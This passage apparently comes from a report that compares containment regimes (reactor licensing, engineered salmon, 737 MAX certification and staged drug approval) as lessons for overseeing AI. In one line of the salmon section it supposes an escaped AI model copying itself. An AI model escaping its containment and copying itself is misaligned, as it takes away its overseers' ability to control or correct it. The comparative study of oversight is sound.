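Part 53 is open to all commercial reactor designs. Campbell explains in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) that the rule centres the application on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different accidents would happen and how bad they would be. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, then show that the design meets them. This approach suits functional containment because it doesn't require a large shell for a reactor that may not need one. It also requires NRC staff who can tell a sound risk estimate from an optimistic one.

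Part 57 would use a simpler test. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026), an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, roughly three years of natural background radiation in the United States. The reactor could contain at most 10 tonnes of fuel, which would cap the possible harm even if the accident analysis were wrong.

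The NRC's July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants depart from the general design criteria, including those on containment, without a formal exemption. It would also use numerical thresholds to define which accidents count as design-basis events, which is meant to focus reviews on "credible, realistic risks". Clear thresholds would make reviews more predictable, but a real danger can fall below them if its risk is underestimated. The designers at Fukushima, for example, had not considered a 14-metre tsunami credible.

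The NRC expects the July proposal to save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commissioners would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the September proposal would also update how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities.

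The October rule lets developers reuse test results from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War oversaw. Developers must identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial plant. Critics worried that the two departments might accept higher risks or weaker containment, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that its safety requirements had not changed.

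An independent review needs experienced reviewers, and the NRC is losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. The NRC also narrowed the role of its safety advisory committee in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

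The same committee asked for a full review of older reactors every ten years. The July proposal would instead let the NRC renew operating licences for 40 years at a time, up from 20, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains. Renewal reviews focus on how the owner will manage ageing equipment and do not compare the whole plant with current design standards.

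## Genetically engineered salmon: a permit that depended on the fish not escaping

A salmon that escapes from a fish farm might breed, much as an escaped AI model might copy itself. The harm could keep growing long after the owner had repaired the containment, whereas radioactive gas that leaks from a reactor eventually decays. US regulators faced this problem when AquaBounty, an American biotechnology company, applied to sell AquAdvantage, an Atlantic salmon that reaches full size in about half the usual time. The fish carries a growth hormone gene from the Chinook salmon, controlled by DNA from the ocean pout, an eel-like fish.

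The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the salmon in November 2015. Legally, it approved the inserted DNA as an animal drug. The conditions in the FDA's *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2015) limited production to two sites. AquaBounty could produce eggs at Bay Fortune, on Prince Edward Island in Canada, and raise the fish on land in the highlands of Panama. It could not use net pens, the floating cages in which companies usually farm salmon.

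Each additional site needed its own approval and environmental assessment. The FDA approved a farm in Indiana in 2018 and a second egg facility, at Rollo Bay on Prince Edward Island, in 2019, the year the Panama farm closed. Separate approvals made sense because a site's surroundings were part of its containment. An escaped fish would have met warm rivers and hydroelectric dams in Panama, but on Prince Edward Island it would have been within its species' native range.

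### The layers

The approval relied on physical barriers, the biology of the fish and surroundings hostile to escaped fish. The figures below come from the FDA's *Amended Environmental Assessment for Production of AquAdvantage Salmon* (2024), which covers the two Canadian sites.

| Layer | What it does | How well it works | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical barriers | Screens, filters, nets and chlorine stop eggs and fish from leaving with the water | At least four barriers in a row; no known escapes | The same staff look after all of them |
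| Sterility | Pressure treatment gives the eggs a third set of chromosomes | Worked in 99.5% of eggs on average, 2017 to 2022 | Breeding fish have to be fertile |
| All-female stock | Escaped fish cannot breed with each other | 100%, according to the FDA | Fertile females could breed with wild males |
| Surroundings | Salt water kills young salmon | Low to moderate chance that escaped fish survive and spread | Older fish cope better with salt water |

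AquaBounty's staff inspected the critical barriers twice a day. The FDA inspected Bay Fortune in 2008, 2012, 2019 and 2023, and Rollo Bay in 2019 and 2023, and found the barriers in place and working. A Canadian inspector had called Bay Fortune "as escape-proof as one can reasonably expect" in 2001. These inspections gave stronger assurance than a declaration from the applicant, but the FDA inspected Bay Fortune only four times in 15 years and still depended on the company for the daily checks.

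Testing whether the pressure treatment has worked destroys the egg, so AquaBounty tested a sample of 200 to 900 eggs from each batch. It had to destroy the batch unless the sample showed, with 95% confidence, that the treatment had worked in more than 95% of the eggs. If a sample of 200 eggs has no failures, the rule of three puts the batch's failure rate below 1.5% with the same confidence.

The FDA estimated that, in the worst case, the island could hold 30 million AquAdvantage eggs at one time, so even a small failure rate matters. At the average success rate, up to 150,000 of them could be fertile, and at the 5% limit, 1.5 million could be. The FDA also had no data showing that AquAdvantage salmon with the extra chromosomes are sterile. It relied on research on other fish, in which this treatment almost always prevents reproduction.

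The 99.5% average covers only the batches that AquaBounty released. One batch had failed. The company had treated the eggs in that batch in seven groups, and one group fell below the standard. After consulting the FDA, the company destroyed that group and the two it had treated next, although those two had passed. It then redefined the batch as the other four groups, which averaged 99.75%, and shipped them to Indiana.

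This decision was probably sensible, because the company had treated the four groups at a different time and their results were good. But the condition required it to destroy the whole batch, and the company changed what counted as the batch after seeing the results. A stricter rule would have defined a batch before the test, much as reactor rules ban last-minute repairs before a leak test.

The company also needed fertile females to produce more fish. The FDA allowed for about 1,550 that weighed 100 grams or more, and up to 88,000 smaller ones. The sterility treatment did nothing to contain these fish. The breeding "males" were genetic females that AquaBounty had treated with a hormone, and they could not release sperm naturally.

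The estuary next to Bay Fortune is salty enough to kill young salmon, and its temperature can fall below freezing in winter. The local rivers had no Atlantic salmon, which the FDA took as a sign that escapees would not last long. But the brook that runs through the Rollo Bay site supports trout, so escaped salmon might survive there. For this reason, the FDA treated the surroundings as a secondary layer of containment.

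### Why layers multiply, and when they don't

As with the barriers around reactor fuel, the leakage rates multiply if the barriers fail independently. Four barriers that each let through one egg in 100 would together let through one in 100 million, so a building with a million eggs would lose 0.01 eggs on average. If the sterility treatment fails in 0.5% of eggs, the average number of fertile escapees falls to 0.00005.

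Now suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a flood sweeps away the building and everything in it. Write *p* for the chance of getting past one barrier, *n* for the number of barriers and *c* for the chance of the flood. The total chance that an egg gets out is roughly

*p*^*n* + *c* = 0.00000001 + 0.001.

Including the flood makes the total risk 100,000 times higher, and the flood accounts for almost all of it. Two more barriers of the same kind would make the risk without a flood 10,000 times smaller but barely change the total. The average loss is 1,000 eggs, but almost none escape in 999 cases out of 1,000, and a million escape in the remaining case.

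A flood would not affect sterility, so only about 5,000 of the million escaped eggs could produce fertile fish. Adding a different kind of containment layer therefore helps more than adding another screen. But the fertile breeding stock would escape in the same flood, and a careless operator could weaken both kinds of layer, because the company's staff maintained the screens and treated the eggs.

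Legal Planet's *Do GMO Salmon Pose an Environmental Threat?* (2012) raised the possibility that a hurricane or sabotage could defeat several safeguards at once, and noted that the assessment had considered both. According to the FDA's later assessment, Bay Fortune is 7.6 metres above sea level, and the highest sea level recorded on that coast was 4.23 metres. When the remains of Hurricane Fiona hit the island in 2022, with winds above 170 km/h, backup generators kept both sites running. Most of the barriers are screens and filters that need no electricity.

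This is reasonable evidence that the fish would not escape in an ordinary flood, but not in one far beyond the record, as at Fukushima. The FDA thought a deliberate release was more likely than a natural disaster. Fences, locks, cameras and alarms protected the sites against intruders but would do less to stop an employee with a key.

In a statement quoted in The Fish Site's *FDA puts AquaBounty's genetically engineered salmon back under the spotlight*, AquaBounty said its farms and safeguards had operated without issue for over 20 years. By the rule of three, 20 years without an escape shows with 95% confidence only that escapes happen less than about once every seven years. The claim that escape was almost impossible therefore had to rest on the analysis of the containment layers.

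### The ruling

Fishing and environmental groups sued the FDA over the approval. In December 2019, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn* that the agency could regulate engineered animals as drugs. The court's second ruling in the same lawsuit, *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2020), concerned the salmon themselves.

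Judge Vince Chhabria found that the FDA had carefully shown why the fish were unlikely to escape, survive and establish a population, but had not properly studied what such a population would do to wild salmon. The agency's own method defined risk as the chance of exposure multiplied by the chance of harm if exposure happened, and the agency had worked out only the chance of exposure.

The judge acknowledged that this might look like a technicality, but he thought it mattered because AquaBounty was clearly going to need more farms, and each would add to the chance of an escape. The FDA had already relied on the 2015 assessment when it approved the Indiana farm. If the agency did not study the consequences at the start, it might never do so.

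He held that the FDA had violated the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. It had also violated the Endangered Species Act by concluding, without adequate analysis, that the approval would have no effect on the endangered salmon of the Gulf of Maine. He ordered the agency to complete its assessment and reconsider that conclusion.

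The FDA had also argued that it must ignore the environmental findings when deciding whether the drug was safe. The judge rejected this because the drug law defines safety in terms of the health of people and animals, and that includes wild salmon. The agency still won on the drug law claim because it had required containment, partly to keep the engineered fish "pure" by preventing them from breeding with wild ones, and this also protected the wild fish.

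The judge left the approval in place, although courts normally cancel one that rests on an unlawful assessment. The existing precautions made the short-term danger low, and the FDA could finish its analysis before approving any more farms. Cancelling the approval would probably have forced AquaBounty to destroy its fish, a waste if the agency could correct its mistakes. According to The Counter's *FDA must reassess potential environmental impact of GM salmon, federal judge rules*, the company was disappointed but stressed that the judge had confirmed the "low" threat to the environment.

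### The FDA's second assessment

The FDA published a draft in November 2022. Center for Food Safety and Earthjustice, which represented the groups that sued, said the draft was better than the 2015 version but still did not meet the law's requirements. The FDA published the final version in September 2024, almost four years after the ruling.

This time the FDA assumed that a large number of salmon had escaped and established a population in Maine. If the escaped fish were fertile, it rated interbreeding with wild salmon and competition for food as potentially "high" in severity, meaning severe and irreversible. It rated the same harms from sterile fish as low and moderate. The FDA assessed only harm in the United States, because American law leaves effects on Canada's environment to Canada, where the fish lived.

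The FDA's *Amended Finding of No Significant Impact* (2024) reached the same overall conclusion as in 2015. However, the agency changed its finding on endangered salmon from "no effect" to "may affect" but "not likely to adversely affect", and the National Marine Fisheries Service agreed.

The calculation explains why the overall conclusion did not change:

*R* = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*H*|*E*)

The risk, *R*, is the chance of exposure, *P*(*E*), multiplied by the chance of harm if exposure happens, *P*(*H*|*E*). The FDA gave a hypothetical example in which the chance of exposure is one in a million. Even if exposure were certain to cause harm, the risk would be 0.000001 × 1, or one in a million.

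A probability can't be more than 1, so nothing the FDA learned about harm could have raised the risk above the chance of exposure. Once the agency had called that chance negligible, it had to call the risk negligible too. The equation also has no term for severity, so it gives the same result for a one-in-a-million chance of losing ten wild fish as for the same chance of losing the whole population. The FDA did rate severity separately, but concluded that the likely impacts were negligible "regardless of their possible severity".

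### Is a low probability enough?

The best argument for the FDA's focus on preventing escapes is that every activity has some conceivable disastrous outcome, and a regulator that studied all of them would never approve anything. Studying the consequences of an escape also produces weak evidence, because nobody can safely release engineered salmon into the wild to see what happens. The FDA reported high uncertainty about the harm but very little about the chance of exposure. The extra years of work did not change its decision.

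The best argument for the groups that sued is that nobody can judge whether a probability is low enough without knowing what harm could result. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing some farmed fish might be acceptable, but the same chance of permanently damaging an endangered species might not. The risk also grows with the number of farms. If each farm had a 1% chance of a serious escape over its lifetime, the chance of at least one serious escape across ten farms would be almost 10%. "Negligible" was also the FDA's judgement, based on inspections and design, and it could be wrong.

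The second argument is more convincing for a fish that can breed, because an escape could be impossible to reverse. A regulator can also use the likely harm from an escape to decide how much protection to require, as the FAA does when it matches a rocket's safety system to the harm a failure would cause. The FDA could have demanded stronger protection for the fertile breeding stock than for the sterile fish, since its analysis identified the breeding stock as the greatest danger. The ruling did not require this, because it obliged the agency to study the consequences of an escape but not to act on them in any particular way.

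### The end of the farms

AquaBounty never opened more farms, which would have tested the new assessment. It had been building a large one in Ohio, but in 2024 it sold the Indiana farm and put Rollo Bay up for sale, according to Friends of the Earth's *Aquabounty Shutters GE Salmon Facility*. On 11 December 2024, less than three months after the FDA finished its assessment, AquaBounty (2024) announced that it would close Bay Fortune, its last working farm, and kill all the remaining fish.

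AquaBounty said it did not have enough cash to continue. Agri-Pulse's *GE salmon company AquaBounty shuts down operations* also mentions years of litigation and a lack of consumer acceptance. The fish died because the company ran out of money, four years after the court avoided an order that would have destroyed them.

Running out of money also threatens containment, because a company that cannot pay its staff cannot inspect its screens twice a day. A shortage of money could weaken every layer that depends on people at once, just as a flood could break every screen. AquaBounty planned to kill its fish over several weeks while it laid off nearly all its staff. A regulator could reduce this danger by requiring the licence holder to set aside enough money in advance to close the site safely.

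## Airliners: type certification and its repair after the 737 MAX

Unlike AquaBounty's fish, which were meant to stay in their buildings, an airliner has to operate among the public. Its boundary is the flight envelope, the range of speeds, loads and angles in which it can fly safely. The manufacturer must show that equipment failures will not push the aircraft outside that range. In March 2017, the FAA accepted that Boeing had shown this for the 737 MAX. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

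### Three approvals

An airliner needs three approvals in the United States. The type certificate covers the design. The production certificate lets a manufacturer build aircraft to that design, as the FAA's *Production Approvals* explains. The airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. A good design does not protect anyone if the factory departs from it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing's workers had left out four bolts.

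After the MAX crashes, the Transportation Department appointed a special committee to review the FAA's aircraft certification process. According to its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), type certification usually takes five to eight years. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. If a feature is too new for the existing rules, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer and the FAA then agree on the means of compliance, which may be an analysis, a laboratory test or a flight test.

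Inspectors check that the parts under test match the drawings, so a manufacturer cannot test a better part than the one it will sell. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft to verify the company's data. Finally, the manufacturer certifies that the design complies, and the FAA must find that it does.

A manufacturer can also amend an old certificate. Under the changed product rule, the review then concentrates on the changes and whatever they affect. Some of those areas can still follow older rules if the current ones would be impractical or add little safety. Boeing used this route for the MAX, whose certificate dates from 1967. The experts the Special Committee interviewed said a new certificate would not have made the aircraft safer. But the committee concluded that reviewers should look harder at how small changes add up over the years.

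### One catastrophe in a billion hours

Engineers grade each possible failure by its worst likely effect, and the grade determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Grade | Typical effect | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew, or less control | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion |

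The last limit comes from old accident statistics. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

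No flight test could confirm this, because doing so would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts and duplicate the parts that matter most. If three independent computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. As with reactor barriers, this calculation can be badly wrong if the failures share a cause. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, there must also be no single failure that is catastrophic, however unlikely.

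Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate of this kind. The aviation standard DO-178 instead requires developers to trace every requirement through the code to a test. Levy and Perl report that no airliner crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with that finding, because the aircraft's software worked as specified, but the specification was dangerous.

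### How Boeing graded MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

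Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016 it extended the system to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the most MCAS could move it at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The low-speed version also no longer needed a high g-force reading before it acted, so a false reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was now enough to trigger it.

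In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's hazard analysis of MCAS. Boeing had graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". To check the grade, it put pilots in a simulator and moved the simulated tail as MCAS would. It did not simulate a broken sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. After extending MCAS to low speeds, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept the grade.

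The hazard grade depended on how pilots were expected to respond. Boeing assumed they would recognise the problem, counter it at once and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

A calculation shows how much work they were doing. Suppose a sensor triggers MCAS by mistake once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major failure, and let *q* be the chance that the crew then loses control. The rate of crashes per hour is

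0.00001 × *q*.

This stays below one in a billion only if *q* is below 0.0001, so Boeing's grade was safe only if fewer than one crew in 10,000 would lose control. Testing that in a simulator would require about 30,000 crews, with none of them losing control. The NTSB examined three in-service flights on which the fault occurred, and two of them crashed.

### What the FAA's staff knew

The FAA divided the certification of the MAX into 93 plans. It initially kept 58 and gave 35 to Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit of Boeing employees who check compliance on the FAA's behalf.

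The Special Committee says that FAA staff kept responsibility for the flight controls, including MCAS, through several years of design review before delegating it. Both Boeing and the FAA tested MCAS in certification flights. But *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

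The FAA relied on Boeing to point out significant changes, and Boeing did not flag MCAS (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*). Boeing's application listed 12 significant changes, and MCAS fell under one called "system revisions". A separate FAA group decided what pilots needed to learn. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Pilots' manuals left MCAS out.

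### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali with a replacement sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew used the cut-out switches to cut electrical power to the tail and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

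Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it until the last few times, and all 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX suddenly read 59 degrees higher than its counterpart on the other side. This crew did use the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the column. About half a minute before the crash, electrical power appears to have been back on. MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died.

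NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in a press release that neither crew had responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected. The House committee's Democratic staff went further and argued that the regulatory system was broken if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months. The Special Committee thought the system was effective but needed adjusting.

The House committee's argument is stronger on MCAS, because FAA guidance permitted the assumptions that failed. But the aircraft was not fully compliant. During the later redesign, Boeing determined that some of the tail's wiring broke the FAA's rules on keeping wires apart, a violation the original certification had missed.

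### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate the review of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. It also approves the individual members of a company's review unit and can fine managers who interfere with them.

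The Act did not end exceptions for old designs. It barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew alerting system after December 2022, which would have blocked the last two MAX models. Congress lifted the deadline for them on condition that Boeing made safety improvements across the MAX family.

Later reviews found that problems remained after the Act passed. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation OIG reported that Boeing's ODA was still not structured to make its members independent enough. Two of the OIG's 14 recommendations were still open in June 2026, including one to update the changed product rule for new technology in old designs. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

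### Is delegation capture?

The House committee blamed the FAA's weak oversight on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. As early as 1973, Congressman Jack Brooks said of the FAA's system that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". Boeing pays the employees who check its work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

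The usual reply is that the FAA could not do the work alone. Its certification service had about 1,340 staff when the Special Committee reported, compared with about 7,500 private designees. Replacing every designee with a full-time official would make the service more than six times as large, though many designees do FAA work only part-time. World of Aviation reports that the FAA's Boeing office had 47 employees. The FAA later spent more than 60,000 hours on the MAX's return to service, enough to occupy all 47 for almost eight months.

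Expertise is also scarce. The Special Committee argued that engineers who move to the regulator gradually lose touch with the newest technology, while designees work with it every day. Canada and the European Union delegate some of this work too.

This is a convincing case against abolishing delegation, but it does not justify how the FAA delegated. An agency short of staff can reasonably let a company check familiar parts, but the agency should decide which parts are familiar. The FAA needed enough experts of its own to notice that MCAS had changed and to ask what would happen if a sensor failed. An outside auditor, as now proposed for AI companies, would not be the applicant's employee, but would face the same difficulty if the applicant chose what to show.

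### Correcting aircraft in service

Certificate holders and airlines must report certain defects to the FAA. If the agency finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or modify the aircraft, or to operate it differently, by a deadline. It issued 1,809 of them from 2013 to 2017, or about one a day. Other countries receive the directives and decide what to require of aircraft on their own registers.

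Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on the MAX. It gave airlines three days to add a clearer procedure for a runaway horizontal stabilizer to the flight manual. The directive did not change the software, so it again relied on the pilots.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that MCAS, if left unfixed, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even assuming that 99 in 100 crews responded correctly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. American flight records contained no case of a runaway stabilizer on a MAX, so they gave no warning of the problem.

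After the Ethiopian crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The FAA waited until satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two accidents, and grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash. The burden of proof then returned to Boeing, which had to satisfy the FAA before the MAX could carry passengers again.

This took 20 months. The FAA kept every finding of compliance on the MCAS changes for its own staff. The table lists the main design changes, as FAA (2020) describes them.

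| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could trigger MCAS | The software compares both sensors and will not activate MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could act again and again | It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high |
| Repeated movements could overpower the pilots | The software stops moving the tail while the control column can still counteract it |
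| A rare computer fault could also move the tail | The two flight computers check each other's commands |

In its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew followed an emergency procedure. This mattered because the evidence on pilot reaction times was still doubtful. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of those times during the same review.

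After the new design was approved on 18 November 2020, a directive still required airlines to install the changes and test both sensors on each aircraft before it flew passengers again. Pilots at US airlines also had to complete special training. By contrast, the fix in a driverless-car recall does not need the regulator's approval.

### Aircraft that outlive their proof

An aircraft can also become unsafe without any change to its design. On 28 April 1988, a 19-year-old Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. It had made almost 90,000 flights. Each had stretched the metal slightly as the cabin pressure rose, and small cracks had grown along a joint until they linked up.

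The FAA had already ordered inspections of such joints, but its directive covered fewer of them than Boeing had recommended. The NTSB criticised both the airline's maintenance and the narrower directive.

Congress passed a law on ageing aircraft in 1991. Under the rules that followed, the FAA or its representatives inspect older airliners and their maintenance records, first after 14 years in service and then at least every seven years. Airlines must also have inspection programs to find cracks before they become dangerous. Since 2010, manufacturers have had to set a limit on the flights or hours for which their evidence about metal fatigue remains valid. An airline cannot fly the aircraft past that limit unless someone produces new evidence to extend it, so the structure's approval expires with the evidence instead of being grandfathered.

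The FAA has also made manufacturers prove part of an old design again. In 1996, a fuel tank exploded on a Boeing 747 after takeoff from New York, killing 230 people. In 2001, the FAA ordered companies to review the fuel tanks of airliners it had approved years earlier. The rule, still in federal regulations, gave the companies behind some tank modifications until June 2003 or later to comply.

### Software that learns

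Requirements-based proof becomes harder when software learns from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. A developer can require a camera system to recognise a runway, but cannot list every pattern of light that counts as one. EASA (2026) acknowledges that it may be difficult to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking a requirement into smaller ones, as developers do with ordinary software.

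In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover AI that assists people and AI that acts under human oversight. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA published a proposed third version of its technical guidance in June 2026, and in September it still described the specifications as a proposal.

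The applicant would have to define the conditions in which the system is meant to work and show that the training data represents them. It would then test how well the system performs on unfamiliar or distorted inputs, and monitor it in service. This evidence is reasonable, but it doesn't obviously demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

Mathematical proof can help with very small networks. Levy and Perl describe exact checks on 300-neuron networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, but the computation becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. They prefer a statistical method that came within 1% of the exact answers in under 16 minutes. It assumes that the network's confidence scores can be made to fit a bell curve. A one-in-a-billion claim would rest on the extreme end of that curve, where a small error in its shape could greatly change the answer.

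An alternative is to rely less on the learned part. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if its output gets a full, independent check. When a person does the check, EASA wants authorities to ask whether that role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

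## Medicines: staged approval, closed distribution and the review of drugs already sold

An aircraft maker can use the failure rates of a flight computer's parts to estimate how often the computer will fail. Nobody understands the human body well enough to make such an estimate for a new drug, so the evidence has to come from giving the drug to people. The FDA limits the danger by letting a drug reach more people in stages, and a company must show good results at one stage before moving to the next.

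### From a few dozen people to the whole market

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, which describes the results, how the company makes the drug, and how it plans to test the drug on people. If the FDA does not object within 30 days and an independent ethics committee agrees, the first human trial can begin. The FDA can stop a trial at any time by ordering a clinical hold.

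| Phase | Typical number of people | Main purpose | If nobody has a particular side effect, its rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | Find a safe dose | 1 in 27 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether the drug seems to work in patients | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Several hundred to about 3,000 | Compare it with a placebo or another treatment | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three to 80, 300 and 3,000 people. It overstates how well the later phases can rule out rare harms, because some participants usually take a placebo or another drug. Under international guidelines, about 1,500 people in total should take a medicine meant for long-term use, including at least 100 who take it for a year.

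The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. A standard review takes about ten months once the FDA accepts the application. About one in six drugs that enter human trials gets approval, on average about eight years after the first trial.

Approval greatly increases the number of people exposed to a drug. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has a 26% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 people, but it would harm about 100 people in a million. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that people in trials often differ in health from later users, who may have several illnesses at once.

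After approval, a company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. The FDA can require further studies and restrict the distribution of drugs with exceptional risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. Reports from doctors work best for unusual injuries. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient had one. Merck sold Vioxx for five years before a trial for a different use revealed the danger in 2004.

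The permission also has a wide gap, because American doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that the permission doesn't allow the company to promote.

### The disasters behind the rules

In 1937, an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and sold the mixture without testing its safety. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. FDA inspectors recovered most of the 240 gallons by following sales records and prescriptions. In 1938, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, but an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

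Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, injured about 10,000 babies worldwide in the late 1950s and early 1960s, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. About 20,000 Americans still took it, because the company that wanted to sell it had given doctors more than two million tablets for what it called clinical trials.

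The drug had reached patients through testing, which the law barely controlled. In 1962, Congress gave the FDA power over human trials and ended automatic approval. It also required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

### Thalidomide's return

The FDA approved thalidomide in July 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy. People with AIDS were already importing it illegally, and researchers had found 34 children with birth defects caused by the drug in South America, where doctors had continued to use it for leprosy. Celgene, the manufacturer, could sell it only through a closed scheme, the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (STEPS). STEPS is the closest drug regulation comes to containment. Its boundary was unusual because the drug had to enter the patient's body but never reach a fetus.

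| Who | What they had to do |
|---|---|
| Celgene | Supply the drug only to registered pharmacies |
| Prescriber | Register, counsel the patient, and prescribe no more than 28 days' supply, without automatic refills |
| Pharmacy | Register, and confirm the patient's enrolment before dispensing |
| Every patient | Enrol, sign a consent form, and answer regular surveys |
| Women who could become pregnant | Use two methods of contraception; take a pregnancy test before starting, weekly for the first month, and then every two or four weeks |
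| Men | Use condoms with such women, because the drug could be present in semen |

Permission under STEPS ran out every 28 days, so the supply stopped if someone forgot a step. Under most of the permits in earlier sections, by contrast, the operator can continue until the regulator intervenes. But STEPS was a weak way to stop use in an emergency, because nobody could take back the capsules already in a patient's home, and a single dose early in pregnancy can injure a fetus. The scheme had to prevent pregnancies, because detecting one might come too late to avoid the injury.

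More than 100,000 patients had enrolled by the mid-2000s, with only a few known pregnancies during treatment and no known birth of an injured baby. But most patients were older people whose doctors prescribed the drug for cancer. If one in 20 patients could have become pregnant, that was about 5,000 women. By the rule of three, no injured babies among 5,000 women would show only that each woman's risk of having one was below about one in 1,700.

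How well closed distribution works depends heavily on who takes the drug. Many users of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, are young women. Since 2006, its American scheme has enrolled prescribers, pharmacies and patients and required pregnancy tests. In one large California health plan, pregnancies fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 per 1,000 courses of treatment after the scheme began, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA still received 200 to 300 reports of pregnancies a year in the 2010s.

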